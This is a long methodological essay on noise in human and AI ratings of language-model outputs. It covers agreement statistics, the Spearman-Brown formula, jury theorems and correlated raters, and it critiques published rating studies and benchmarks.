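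With three raters, these estimates are very rough. Kishore's simulation used three models and estimated the variance in their severity at 0.077, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 4.1. The estimate of variation between repeated runs, which was based on thousands of scores, had an interval from 0.104 to 0.112. Scoring more outputs cannot fix the estimate of level noise, because each rater supplies only one level of severity. If severity follows a bell curve, even with a precise average for every rater, 10 raters give an interval from about half the estimated variance to more than three times it. With 30 raters, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.8 times the estimate.

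Published studies often have fewer raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) used seven AI raters but only two human ones, so its evidence on differences in human severity came from comparing just two people. *Interrater Reliability for Multilevel Data* found in simulations that small numbers of raters were the main source of bias and imprecision in estimates of agreement.

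If three permanent employees do all of a company's rating, the company can avoid this problem by treating them as the whole population and measuring their differences directly. The results then can't be generalized to the next person it hires.

### When not everyone can rate everything

A full audit, in which 30 raters each judge the same 200 outputs, takes 6,000 judgments. Sending each output to only five raters takes 1,000, and the analysis still works if the auditor plans who judges what. The auditor should assign outputs at random, so that every rater shares outputs with many others. If one rater sees only medical answers and another sees only code, a low average could come from a severe rater or from bad answers, and the auditor can't tell which from the ratings alone. Having everyone judge a small common set of outputs also helps.

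When the table has gaps, the simple mean-square formulas no longer apply. In *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (2025), ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark compare several alternatives and recommend fitting a random-effects model by maximum likelihood, which finds the variance components that make the observed scores most probable. For yes-or-no labels, an earlier version of the work, *How to estimate ICCs for interrater reliability from incomplete designs*, favors Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower method, because it is more accurate.

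A few scores missing at random do little harm. When Kishore deleted 3 percent of the simulated scores at random, no component changed by more than 0.001. Gaps that aren't random are more worrying, because if raters skip the outputs they find confusing, the auditor loses the cases on which they would have disagreed.

### What the agreement statistics report

Many rating operations report a single measure of agreement instead of calculating variance components. The common measures give very different impressions of the same twelve scores.

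| Statistic | What it reports | Result for the twelve scores |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often two raters give exactly the same score | 17% |
| Cohen's kappa | Exact agreement between two raters, beyond what chance would produce | 0 for A and B, 0 for A and C, 0.38 for B and C |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Agreement beyond chance among any number of raters, with credit for near misses if the user chooses | 0.71 |
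| ICC | The share of the variance that comes from differences between outputs | 0.76, or 0.82 if differences in severity don't count as error |

Percent agreement and ordinary kappa treat a 5 and a 6 as a complete disagreement, so they suit categories better than scores. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. With squared distances as weights, it estimates the ICC.

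Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead. Measured as squared distance, the average disagreement between two scores for the same answer is 4, and the average between any two of the twelve scores is 13.8. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/13.8, or about 0.71. It can be calculated with ratings missing, so it is a common choice for messy data. The lower ICC value applies if a score of 7 has to mean the same thing whoever gives it, and the higher one applies if only the ranking of the answers matters.

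A shared error can even make scores look more reliable. Kishore built a preference for long texts into the simulated AI scores. This increased the score differences between outputs, which counted as signal under the theory.

Skewed labels cause a different problem. Suppose two raters review the same 100 outputs and either flag each one as harmful or let it through. In all three of these cases, they agree on 96.

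| Case | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is common | 48 | 4 | 48 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Harm is rare | 2 | 4 | 94 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| One rater never flags anything | 0 | 4 | 96 | 96% | 0 | 0.96 |

(In the rare-harm case, each rater flags two outputs that the other lets through.)

Percent agreement is a poor measure here because a rater who approves everything without reading it scores 96 percent. Kappa for that rater is 0. Its fall to 0.48 in the rare-harm case reflects real disagreement, though it is sometimes called a distortion. The raters agreed on only two of the six outputs that at least one of them flagged. However, kappa can mislead when used to compare two sets of outputs, because it changes with the frequency of harm even if the raters are equally careful. Krippendorff's alpha for categories falls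 in almost the same way. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, stays high when one label dominates, but it is also 0.96 for the rater who never flags anything.

The choice of statistic can reverse a comparison. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports how often repeated verdicts agreed on whether answers met given criteria. Agreement was 94.6 percent on medical questions and 95.0 percent on science questions. Kappa was higher for medicine (0.88 versus 0.86), but AC1 was higher for science (0.92 versus 0.90).

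For harmful outputs, the counts are more useful than any of the coefficients. With the counts, the auditor can also avoid being misled by kappa, which will be higher in an audit that deliberately includes many dangerous outputs than it would be for the same raters on ordinary traffic.

The ICC has a similar problem, because it depends on how much the outputs differ. With noise² of 2 and a variance between outputs of 6.22, the ICC is 0.76. If the auditor had chosen four answers of similar quality, with a variance of only 0.5, the same raters with the same noise would have an ICC of 0.20. An audit should therefore also report noise in points, which here is the square root of 2, or about 1.4.

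An estimated ICC can even be negative, when the outputs' average ratings differ by less than you'd expect from the raters' noise alone. This happened in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), where experts judged AI-generated plans for lung cancer research. The study tested whether giving the agents extra "skills" improved their work, and the difference it found was smaller than the average gap between two experts rating the same output. The paper mentions insufficient rater training and a lack of real differences between the plans as possible reasons for the negative ICC, but the ICC alone can't distinguish between them.

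### An early audit of AI benchmarks

Kejriwal and colleagues applied the book's framework to benchmarks that test common sense. In their laboratory setting, six people, including three researchers on the study, answered 2,379 questions about vacations, camping, bad weather and dental cleanings. About half the questions asked for a rating from 1 to 4, and the rest were true or false. Level noise was lower for the true-or-false version on three of the four topics.

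The online setting was closer to how companies usually collect labels. On the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, 244 workers judged whether sentences such as "He drinks milk" were plausible, with five workers for each of 2,000 sentences. They were unanimous on 1,249, split four to one on 497 and split three to two on 254. They disagreed, for example, about a sentence on a dog playing volleyball. The benchmark's answer key gives a single answer for every sentence, so its users can't tell from it that workers disagreed on more than a third of them.

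These counts are more informative than the study's noise measures. The study defines level noise as the spread of the workers' average labels. But the workers saw different sentences, an average of about 41 each, so their average labels also depend on which sentences they saw. About half the sentences were meant to be plausible, so chance alone would produce a spread of about 16 percentage points among workers who labeled 10 sentences each, and 5 points among workers who labeled 100. This may well explain why level noise fell below 5 percent when Kejriwal and colleagues kept only workers who had labeled many sentences.

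Their modified measure of pattern noise is also flawed, because it records how much disagreement varies from question to question, not how much there is. As they acknowledge, it can be low when raters disagree a lot but to a similar extent on every question. For example, it would be zero if exactly one worker in five dissented on every sentence. They also never showed a worker the same sentence twice, so they couldn't measure occasion noise.

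To measure how noise affects a human score, the study treated each rater in turn as the test-taker and used the majority view of the others as the answer key. Accuracy in the laboratory was typically above 85 percent, with a margin of error of about 3 to 5 points either way. The headline finding that noise can shift human performance by almost 10 percent appears to come from the full width of these margins. But even with a perfect answer key, a test-taker who gets 90 percent on 300 questions has a margin of 3.4 points, because 300 questions are a limited sample. Most of the 10 percent is therefore probably not due to noise in the labels.

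Kejriwal and colleagues ran a more direct test on a version of ChatGPT that is now very old. They took 100 sentences from each level of agreement and graded its answers against both the workers' majority view and the published key. On unanimous sentences, it scored 95 percent by both. On four-to-one sentences, it scored 90 percent by the majority view and 86 by the published key, and on three-to-two sentences it scored 70 and 76. The choice of key shifted the score by 4 to 6 points where workers disagreed, but the two shifts went in opposite directions. If these rates held for all 2,000 sentences, ChatGPT's overall accuracy would be 90.6 percent by one key and 90.4 by the other.

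## How much noise rater studies have found

The agreement rates people still quote for preference labels come from the research that led to ChatGPT and Claude. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI paid workers to choose the better of two summaries. The workers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time (±4 points). Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on workers' rankings of AI answers. Those workers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and a second group that had supplied no training labels agreed 77.3 percent of the time.

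Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that the company's researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time on which answer was more helpful or harmless. Anthropic had largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Coin tosses would produce 50 percent agreement, so all these figures are well above chance but well below perfect agreement. The models involved were retired long ago, but agreement rates are still interpreted the same way.

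### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two raters each pick the better answer with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Each rater is right about 84 percent of the time when agreement is 73 percent, and about 76 percent of the time when agreement is 63 percent. OpenAI's 73 percent figure has a 4-point margin of error, so its raters could each be right anywhere from 81 to 87 percent of the time.

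This estimate is too optimistic because the formula assumes that every comparison is equally hard. If half the comparisons were so easy that everyone got them right, and the other half so hard that everyone guessed, raters would agree 75 percent of the time and be right 75 percent of the time, but the formula would put their accuracy at 85 percent. Any variation in difficulty raises the estimate in this way, so 84 percent is the highest average accuracy that fits 73 percent agreement between two raters from the same pool.

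Shared errors reduce accuracy more. The equation has a second solution, in which each rater is right only 16 percent of the time and the two still agree 73 percent of the time. That is implausible for a whole dataset but could easily be true of part of one. Suppose that in 20 of 100 comparisons the worse answer is more polished, and each rater prefers it 84 percent of the time. In the other 80, each rater is right 84 percent of the time. Agreement is still 73 percent, but accuracy is only 70 percent. A majority vote of a very large panel would raise accuracy only to 80 percent, because the panel would get all 20 of the polished cases wrong.

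Anthropic's 63 percent agreement rate is harder to interpret because it compares two groups, researchers and crowdworkers, who may not be equally accurate. If they were equally accurate, each group was right about 76 percent of the time, but if the researchers were right 90 percent of the time, the crowdworkers were right only 66 percent of the time.

An agreement rate between two people also isn't comparable with the share of comparisons on which any raters disagreed, such as the 39 and 24 percent that Zhang and colleagues found for diverging preferences. Their datasets had several raters per comparison, and each extra rater makes disagreement more likely even if the raters are equally noisy. If each rater is independently right 84 percent of the time, there will be some disagreement on 27 percent of comparisons with two raters, 40 percent with three, and 50 percent with four.

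### When one person scores similar things differently

Two people may disagree because they have different tastes or because one of them would have answered differently an hour later. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the second cause in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored language models' answers on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm).

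Ghafouri's team used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

Some raters gave very different scores to identical or similar items. One PRISM participant said "Hello", received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

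The overall rates are less reliable than these cases. In PRISM, nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 71, the person scored two different responses and may have been right to score them differently. An appendix also gives a much higher rate, 54.9 percent of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity cutoff. The rate for the median PRISM participant, 56.4 percent, is consistent with that higher figure. Because the two overall rates are so far apart, neither is safe to quote as PRISM's level of noise.

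The strictest comparison keeps only the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by likely cause. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real opinion but gave a score because the task required one. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They attributed another 14 to preferences made up on the spot, as with the scores of 87 and 54 for the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled opinion.

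But all 44 were in the sample because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so they show how far apart one person's scores can be, not how often that happens. To estimate occasion noise, an auditor would also need the repeats whose scores matched. The classification is also partly circular. One criterion for a non-attitude was that the coder couldn't think of a plausible preference, so it isn't surprising that all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries ended up in that category.

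The PluriHarms rate has a different problem. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers judged one prompt more harmful. In one pair, the first prompt asked what kinds of personal details a named school records, and the second asked only about grades. In 106 observations, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. An appendix classes these 106 as consistent, but their differences are large enough to count toward the headline 240.

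The other three pairs, which the researchers considered equivalent, give cleaner evidence of noise. For these pairs, 29 percent of observations differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30.

Even there, not all of the difference is noise, because many raters reacted to the wording in the same direction. The average score was 15 points lower for the second reactor prompt than for the first, perhaps because a plan to maximize output sounds less sinister than ignoring alarms. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software, one mentioning a security researcher and the other a student of penetration testing, give better evidence of noise. Their average scores were only 1 point apart, but 22 percent of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points, some up and some down, including one who went from 93 to 12.

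### Steady raters or strict raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that noisy raters are also more lenient. They split the PluriHarms raters at the median of a measure of inconsistency. The more consistent half scored prompts 13.19 points higher for harm on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If noisy raters do err toward leniency, their errors won't cancel out when ratings are averaged.

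However, the measure of inconsistency doesn't use repeats. The researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance in random groups of the same number of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

Prompts on the same theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues varied this deliberately by having an AI model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to plainly harmful, and selecting from the results. A rater who carefully distinguishes a mild privacy question from a serious one therefore gets a higher ratio.

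Raters near the top of the scale may also have less room to vary. For example, two raters might use only the scores 0 and 100 and give every prompt the same score if they judged it again. They judge 20 prompts, five of them about weapons. The strict rater gives 100 to all five weapons prompts and seven of the others. The lenient rater gives 100 to three of the weapons prompts and two of the others. On weapons, the strict rater's ratio is 0 and the lenient rater's is about 1.5, although neither has any occasion noise.

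Dividing by a rater's own variance corrects for people who squeeze all their scores into a narrow band, but not for limited room at the end of the scale. If limited room explains the result, it should reverse on mild themes, where lenient raters would score almost everything near 0. A more direct test would be to have the same people score the same prompts again a few weeks later. Until someone does that, the 13-point gap is good evidence that raters differ in severity but weak evidence that unsteadiness causes leniency.

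The gap is the difference between the steadier half and the less steady half, although the paper's abstract presents it as the effect of filtering. Dropping the less steady half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The 18.6 percent figure needs a similar correction. To imitate a small rating operation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm score was above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts flipped when they drew only from the steadier half of raters, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the less steady half. The 18.6 percent figure appears to add the two experiments, since 28 of 150 prompts is 18.7 percent. Filtering out the less steady raters flipped 11.3 percent of verdicts.

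Some of the 17 flips would have happened even if raters had been dropped at random. If 52 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, a random half of them has more than a one-in-four chance of having the opposite majority. PluriHarms contains many borderline prompts by design, so a fair test would compare the 17 flips with the number produced by random dropping.

### Large panels

PluriHarms is better suited to measuring differences between people than changes within one person. Because all 100 raters scored all 150 prompts, level noise is easy to separate from other variation in the scores.

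Li and colleagues used this design to study which raters give higher scores. People with more experience of online toxicity rated prompts as more harmful, while men, liberals and more educated people rated them as less harmful. These effects were small. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 percent of the variance in scores, or 6.9 percent when the model included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27.3 percent. A company that balanced its rating pool on these traits would therefore remove only a little of the variation between raters.

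Li and colleagues, who told raters to use their own values, object to calling such disagreement noise. The disagreement would still be noise for a company that applies a single harm policy.

DICES, an earlier dataset published in 2023 by Aroyo and colleagues at Google, has a similar structure. It contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations from deliberately diverse groups of people. In one part, 123 American raters judged the same 350 conversations. In the other, 173 raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with roughly 60 to 70 ratings for each. The smaller part also includes verdicts from safety experts. Researchers who treat these verdicts as correct can use them to check for errors that the whole pool of raters shares.

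### Experts disagree too

Specialists in other fields have also disagreed often, as the psychiatrists who scored mental health advice did. OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 test of AI on the work of 44 occupations, had experienced professionals compare pieces of work without knowing which came from an AI. Two experts agreed 71 percent of the time. They could also call two pieces equally good, so the formula for two-way choices doesn't apply. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, only 5 points below the agreement between two experts, which was itself not very high.

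OpenAI's HealthBench, also from 2025, tests how well chatbots answer health questions. Physicians judged whether the answers met specific criteria, and OpenAI compared each physician's verdicts with those of the others. GPT-4.1, used as a grader, matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did in five of seven subject areas. So individual physicians disagree with their colleagues often enough for a model to represent the group better than a typical member does. Any error the physicians share is part of the standard the model was measured against, so this result doesn't show that the model was right more often.

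The noisiest expert judgments here are about research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark from AI safety researchers' opinions of research proposals, and estimated that other researchers match its labels 77 percent of the time. This is similar to the early OpenAI figures, but it was estimated after a lot of filtering.

Baig's team recruited 10 researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. The team then checked whether the preferences implied by one researcher's scores matched those of the two researchers in the other pair.

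Before discussion, they matched 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, the rate was 49 percent. It rose only for judgments that researchers marked as "strong" confidence, from 59 percent to 68 percent. Each of those groups had fewer than 80 comparisons, so the 9-point rise could easily be luck. That makes the case for filtering by confidence stronger than the case for discussion.

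The benchmark keeps only pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and gave scores at least 2 points apart. A cap on how often any proposal could appear left 92 pairs. The 77 percent comes from the 85 of these on which other researchers' scores weren't tied. Depending on which pairs the cap removed, the figure could have been from 70 to 82 percent. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark partly measures whether others share that person's taste.

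Baig and colleagues treat the confident researcher's label as the correct answer when they call the 77 percent an estimate of researchers' accuracy. If that label is wrong 10 percent of the time and errors are independent, the other researchers are right about 84 percent of the time. If researchers favor the same fashionable topics, both figures could be too high.

The recorded discussions reveal more about why the researchers disagreed than any of the agreement rates. In 17 percent of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can correct both kinds of mistake. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21 percent from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. An hour's conversation is unlikely to settle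 many disagreements of these last two kinds, and they would probably recur if the same people scored the proposals again a month later.

No single study here could isolate every kind of noise:

| Ratings | Design | Noise it can show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's early comparisons; GDPval | Two people compare the same outputs once | Pattern and occasion noise together; differences in severity mostly cancel |
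| PRISM repeats | One person scores the same answer again | Occasion noise, if the consistent repeats are counted too |
| PluriHarms pairs | One person scores two similar prompts | Occasion noise mixed with reactions to wording |
| PluriHarms and DICES panels | Many people judge the same items once | Level noise; pattern and occasion noise together |
| HealthBench | Several physicians judge the same answers | Disagreement overall; level noise if physicians have enough answers in common |
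| TASTE | Four researchers score each proposal before and after discussion | Level noise; pattern and occasion noise together |

TASTE cannot cleanly measure occasion noise. Each researcher scored the proposals twice, but with a discussion in between, so a changed score may reflect a partner's argument.

### What a "noise ratio" measures

Some papers estimate a single noise figure for a whole dataset without having anyone rate the same item twice. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a "noise ratio" of 39 percent for Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Its estimates are 48 percent for SHP, another large set of human preferences, and under 4 percent for HelpSteer, a set of human ratings from Nvidia.

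Each ratio is the share of labels flagged by Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding labeling mistakes. Cleanlab uses a classifier trained to predict the labels and calculates the classifier's typical confidence for each class. It flags a label if the classifier's confidence in a different class is at least as high as its typical confidence for that class. A flag therefore means the label is surprising, given the other labels in the dataset.

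A surprising label may be a slip, or it may be the only correct one. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between a polished wrong answer and a plain right one, and raters choose the polished answer in 900. The classifier learns to predict the polished answer and can flag the 100 correct labels as errors. The noise ratio would then be 10 percent, though 90 percent of the labels are wrong.

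The ratio can also be too high. If half the raters prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, many labels will be hard to predict even if every rater is consistent. In a set of comparisons, a good answer is also labeled the loser whenever the other answer is better. Pan and colleagues train reward models that score one answer at a time, and they list 321,600 samples for the Anthropic data, which matches two answers from each of about 160,800 comparisons. The tool probably judged each answer without seeing the other, so it would have flagged some good answers that were correctly labeled as losers.

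Anthropic's own agreement rate provides a rough check on the 39 percent error rate. If 39 percent of the crowdworkers' labels were wrong, even researchers who never made a mistake would have agreed with only 61 percent of them. The actual researchers agreed with about 63 percent. The margin is small, and the two figures may not cover the same comparisons, but 39 percent seems too high unless the researchers shared some of the crowdworkers' errors.

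The ratio is still useful to Pan and colleagues for deciding how much of a dataset their training method should ignore. In their main tests, they flipped some training labels at random and found that the method still worked well. They left the test labels unchanged and treated them as correct. Any error that the original raters shared was therefore in the test labels too, and a reward model that learned it would have scored better.

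## How many raters to use

Once a team knows how noisy its raters are, it can calculate how much extra raters would help, and at what number they would stop helping, before paying for any.

### The error of an average

Write one rater's error on an output as s + d, where s is the output's shared error and d is how far the rater departs from the pool's average judgment. If n raters score the output, the error of their average is s + D, where D is the average of their n departures. Squaring gives

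(s + D)² = s² + 2sD + D²

Over many random panels, D averages zero, so the middle term drops out. D² is the square of (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n. Multiplying it out produces n squares, which average noise² each, and cross-products such as d₁ × d₂, which average zero if the raters are independent. That leaves n × noise² divided by n², so

expected squared error = shared error² + noise² / n

In the audit of twelve scores, shared error² was 1 and noise² was 1.33. Suppose a large pool of raters has the same values and the team draws new raters from it for every output.

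| Raters per output | Noise² left in the average | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

Adding a second and third rater reduces the error by a total of 0.89. The next seven raters reduce it by another 0.31, and the ninety after that by only 0.12. The error never falls below 1, however many raters are added.

The two parts of the error are equal when the number of raters, n, is noise² divided by shared error². In this example that happens between one and two raters, so even a panel of three has more shared error than noise. With noise² of 8 and shared error² of 0.5, the parts would be equal at 16 raters, and a panel of ten would still be worth enlarging. A team without gold outputs can measure only the noise. Its averages will become steadier with each added rater, but it can't determine from the ratings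 how much error is left.

### Reaching a target reliability

Many teams choose the size of a panel by its reliability instead, because they can estimate that without knowing any correct answers. The reliability of an average is the share of its variance that comes from differences between outputs. If V is the variance between outputs, this share is V / (V + noise² / n). Rewriting it in terms of the ICC of a single rater gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

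reliability of the average = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

Solving for n gives the number of raters needed to reach a target:

n = target × (1 − ICC) / (ICC × (1 − target))

The three psychiatrists who scored mental health advice had a pooled ICC of 0.269, so the average of their scores has a reliability of about 0.52. Reaching 0.8, a common threshold, would take 11 psychiatrists, and reaching 0.9 would take 25. On the boundaries factor, where the ICC was 0.087, reaching 0.8 would take 42 psychiatrists and reaching 0.9 would take 95.

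These forecasts depend on how accurate the ICC is. If the true ICC for boundaries were 0.15, 23 psychiatrists would be enough, but if it were 0.05, the panel would need 76. Data from three raters can't distinguish between those values with any confidence. The formula also assumes that new raters resemble the old ones, but Jafari's team picked its three for their different backgrounds.

Averaging can make judgments reliable even when individual raters often disagree. In a study of political bias, nine people judged which of two countries each of 50 AI responses about state institutions favored. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that their individual agreement was only 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, but that the nine together had a reliability of 0.85. Putting 0.38 into the Spearman-Brown formula gives the same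 0.85, though this doesn't independently confirm the formula, since both figures describe the same ratings. Messing then used the majority view of the nine as the correct answer when testing AI judges.

A reliability of 0.85 means another nine people from the same pool would probably rank the responses in much the same way. Both groups could still be wrong, because shared errors that vary between outputs count as signal in the ICC. Similarly, the average rating from 42 psychiatrists on boundaries could be very stable and still not match the developer's policy.

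Reliability, like the ICC, depends on how much the outputs differ, so a team comparing several good answers will get a very large n. It may be more useful for the team to decide how many points of noise it can accept in the final score. Leaving shared error aside, the standard error of the average is √(noise² / n). The estimate of noise² for the wider pool behind the twelve scores was about 2, so eight raters would reduce the standard error to about half a point, however similar the outputs are.

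### When a majority makes things worse

Averages suit scores, but many judgments are yes-or-no votes, such as whether an answer is harmful or whether an agent may run a command. The standard result on such votes is the Marquis de Condorcet's, published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it assumes that voters are right independently of one another and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent.

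With three raters who are each independently right 70 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is right in either case, so its accuracy is 0.784. With eleven such raters, the majority's accuracy is 0.92.

The same arithmetic runs backwards when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. On outputs where raters are right only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because the harmful part is easy to miss, a majority of eleven is right only 25 percent of the time. Most rating jobs contain outputs of both kinds:

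| Raters | Accuracy where each is right 70% of the time | Accuracy where each is right 40% of the time | Accuracy on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 21 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Going from one rater to eleven raises accuracy by 22 points on the easy outputs and lowers it by 15 on the hard ones. Beyond eleven, accuracy can rise by only 8 more points on the easy outputs but can fall by 25 more on the hard ones, so accuracy on the mix peaks at eleven raters and then falls toward 0.50. According to the Stanford entry, as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which voters are more often right than wrong, plus half the share in which they are right exactly half the time.

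*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) gives a condition under which larger groups remain better despite some hard cases. For any distance from 0.5, voters' accuracy must be that far above 0.5 at least as often as it is that far below. The equal mix fails this test because accuracy is 0.4 on half its outputs and 0.6 on none.

In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* (2015), Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos used simulations and mathematical analysis and found that when groups face tasks of varying difficulty, their average accuracy often peaks at a moderate size. A Santa Fe Institute summary of their research puts the best size at about five to seven randomly selected people for questions such as which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms. According to the abstract of their later paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?*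 (2018), this happens when most tasks are easy but most members are wrong on some surprisingly difficult ones.

Seven raters is not always the right number, because the peak depends on how many outputs are hard. If only one output in ten were hard in the example above, the peak would come at 43 raters instead of 11. To find the peak for its own work, a team would need to know how often most of its raters are wrong about an output. It can't learn this from vote counts, because a vote of eight to three can come from an easy output or a misleading one.

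A voting rule other than majority can help where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose three reviewers each notice a harmful action 40 percent of the time. A majority vote catches 35 percent of such actions, fewer than one reviewer alone would. If a single objection is enough to block an action, the three catch 78 percent, but they also raise more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10 percent of harmless actions, the three together block 27 percent of them. The 78 percent figure also assumes that the reviewers miss things independently, which they often don't.

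### Raters whose errors move together

Raters' votes can be correlated even if the raters never talk to one another. In the equal mix above, where no rater influenced any other, a randomly chosen rater is right 55 percent of the time. That rises to 59 percent if another rater has judged the same output correctly, because the output is more likely to be an easy one. The correlation is only 0.09, but it is enough to keep a majority from ever doing much better than a single rater.

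Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the effective number of raters. To derive it, suppose that each rater's errors have variance v across outputs, and that the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r. The variance of the average of n errors contains n terms of v and n(n − 1) terms of rv, all divided by n²:

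variance of the average error = v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If m independent raters would have the same variance, it equals v / m. Therefore

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0.2 between raters, ten raters are equivalent to 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6, independent raters. Twenty are equivalent to 4.2, and a hundred to 4.8. As the number of raters n grows, the effective number approaches 1 / r, so no panel with this correlation is equivalent to more than five independent raters.

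A team in this position gains more from lowering the correlation than from hiring more raters. If it could halve r to 0.1, ten raters would be worth 5.3 independent ones, more than a hundred raters were worth before. The effect of correlation can be severe with AI judges, which are cheap to add. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that, by one measure, 32 AI judges supplied only about two independent votes.

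The two answers from the beginning are an extreme case, with the polished one overrated by 2 points and the plain one underrated by 2. Shared error accounts for 4 of each rater's mean squared error of 8, so the correlation between raters' errors is 0.5 and no panel can be more accurate than two independent raters. The averaging formula gives the same limit, since even an unlimited panel only halves the mean squared error, from 8 to 4.

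But the two formulas can give different results, because correlation isn't affected by an error that is the same on every output. If all raters score everything 1 point too high and otherwise err independently, r is 0 and the effective number is n, but the average is still 1 point too high. An effective number calculated from correlations can therefore be high even when the panel has a large constant bias.

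The correlation also has to be between raters' errors rather than their scores, so someone has to know the correct judgments for at least some outputs. Correlation between scores is usually a good sign, because raters who can recognize quality will give high scores to the same outputs.

### A misleading answer or a hot room

Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish two kinds of common causes that lead voters to err together. Some bear on the question itself, as when an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage. Others, such as an uncomfortably hot courtroom, are unrelated to the question but affect how well people judge.

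What a rating team should do about correlated errors depends on the same distinction. When a fluent answer contains a false claim, raters' errors are correlated because the answer misleads them in the same way. It will also mislead any other panel from the same pool.

Raters in the same session can make correlated errors because they share working conditions. They may all be at the end of a long shift, have just heard a supervisor complain about leniency, or be using a rating page that hides the last lines of long answers. Adding more raters to that session reduces error only up to a point, because the new raters share the same conditions. Across many sessions with different conditions, these errors are noise and average out.

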